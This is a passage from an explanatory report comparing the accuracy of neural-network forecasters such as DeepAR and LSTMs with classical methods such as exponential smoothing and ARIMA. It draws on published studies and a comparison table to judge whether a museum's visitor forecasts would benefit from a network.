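| DeepAR | 8.05 | 9.23 | 10.91 | 13.60 |
| All 200 networks combined | 8.55 | 8.83 | 9.90 | 12.50 |

DeepAR was about as accurate as exponential smoothing at every forecast horizon. In the 2018 comparison, the LSTM's sMAPE on one-month forecasts of the same series was 64% higher than exponential smoothing's. The re-run changed pooling, tuning and averaging over 50 copies of the model all at once, so it can't show which of them closed the gap.

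The combined forecast of the 200 networks was 8% worse than the combined forecast of the two classical methods in the first month and 8% better in the eighteenth. Averaged over all 18 months, it was 5% better by sMAPE and 2% better by MASE. Each kind of network on its own scored between 13.45 and 13.80 for months 13 to 18, so nearly all of the gain at long horizons came from combining different kinds.

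Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the crossover came more from how the models were trained than from the networks themselves. Forecasting software usually fits classical models to minimise the error one month ahead, while their networks were trained to minimise the error over all 18 months of the forecast. For example, if visits are 10 thousand above average, autoregressive coefficients of 0.90 and 0.95 give forecasts of 9.0 and 9.5 thousand above average for next month, a trivial difference in noisy data. Twelve months ahead, the forecasts are 2.8 and 5.4 thousand above average. Errors one month ahead therefore give little basis for choosing the right coefficient.

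They tested this by fitting Holt's exponential smoothing in both ways. The version fitted to all 18 months did worse at short horizons and better at long ones, as the networks had. A museum that wants forecasts for next year can therefore get some of the same benefit without a network by fitting a simple model to minimize its errors twelve months ahead.

In the extended comparison, which covered all 3,003 series of the competition, DeepAR had an average sMAPE of 12.71, against 13.04 for the two classical methods combined. Its lead was 6% on yearly series, 5% on quarterly ones and only 1% on monthly ones. Yearly series are usually the shortest, so when a network learns from many series, the length of each one matters less than the crossover on single series suggests. But a statistical method published in 2019 also scored 12.71, and DeepAR took 3,193 hours to tune. On the 1,045 monthly series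 alone, training and forecasting with DeepAR took more than six days, while exponential smoothing took 34 minutes.

Other studies don't show a general advantage for LSTMs at long horizons. In the water storage study, the regressions were best for forecasts up to three months ahead and the Temporal Fusion Transformer was best beyond that. The LSTM was worst on average. When Cerqueira and colleagues forecast 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning methods never gained a clear lead, even with 1,000 points. ARIMA had the best average rank, 4.77, followed by the rule-based regression at 4.95 and the penalised linear regression at 4.97. The machine-learning methods made these forecasts recursively, and direct forecasts might have been more accurate.

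Non-linear patterns can also become less useful as the forecast horizon grows. In the logistic map with $r = 4$, a small error in the current value roughly doubles at each step on average. An error of 0.01 grows to about 0.64 after six steps, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. Even a perfect model of the curve can then forecast little beyond the average. The score averaged twelve steps, so this loss of predictability probably explains why the LSTM's lead over the linear models on that process was only 8%, even though the linear models miss its pattern entirely.

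### The comparisons side by side

The margins below use different error measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Data | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerqueira and colleagues, 1 step ahead | 90 series, 18 to 1,000 points | Statistical methods when short, machine learning when long (no neural networks) | Average rank over all sizes: 5.11 for the best machine-learning method, 5.26 for ARIMA |
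| Cerqueira and colleagues, 18 steps ahead | The same | ARIMA | Average rank 4.77, against 4.95 |
| Hewamalage and colleagues, linear processes | One series, 1,800 or 2,400 points | Autoregression | LSTM's error 3% higher |
| Hewamalage and colleagues, logistic map and SETAR | 100 series of 60 points | LSTM | Error 8% and 3% below the best linear model |
| Ratuszny | Six series of 108 quarters | ARIMA | LSTM's error 37% higher |
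| Nie and colleagues | 515 basins, 55,620 to 375,435 training points | Separate linear regressions | Significant on most measures |
| Makridakis and colleagues | 1,045 monthly series, 18 months ahead | 200 networks combined | sMAPE 5% below two classical methods combined; DeepAR alone 3% above them |

In every row where an LSTM or a group of networks wins, it was trained on at least 100 series. None of these studies measures how an LSTM trained on one real series improves as that series gets longer, which is what the museum most needs to know.

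The museum can draw its own crude learning curve from the rolling-origin test. Suppose the LSTM's squared error exceeds the baseline's by 40% of the noise variance at the first origin, with 48 training windows, and by 22% at the last, with 76. Under the break-even formula, the gap approaches $-b$ in proportion to $1/n$, which puts the crossover at about 265 windows, or 23 years of records. If the second gap were 24% instead of 22%, the crossover would move to 52 years. A few test months can't measure a gap to within two percentage points, so the curve can suggest whether the gap is narrowing but not when it will close.
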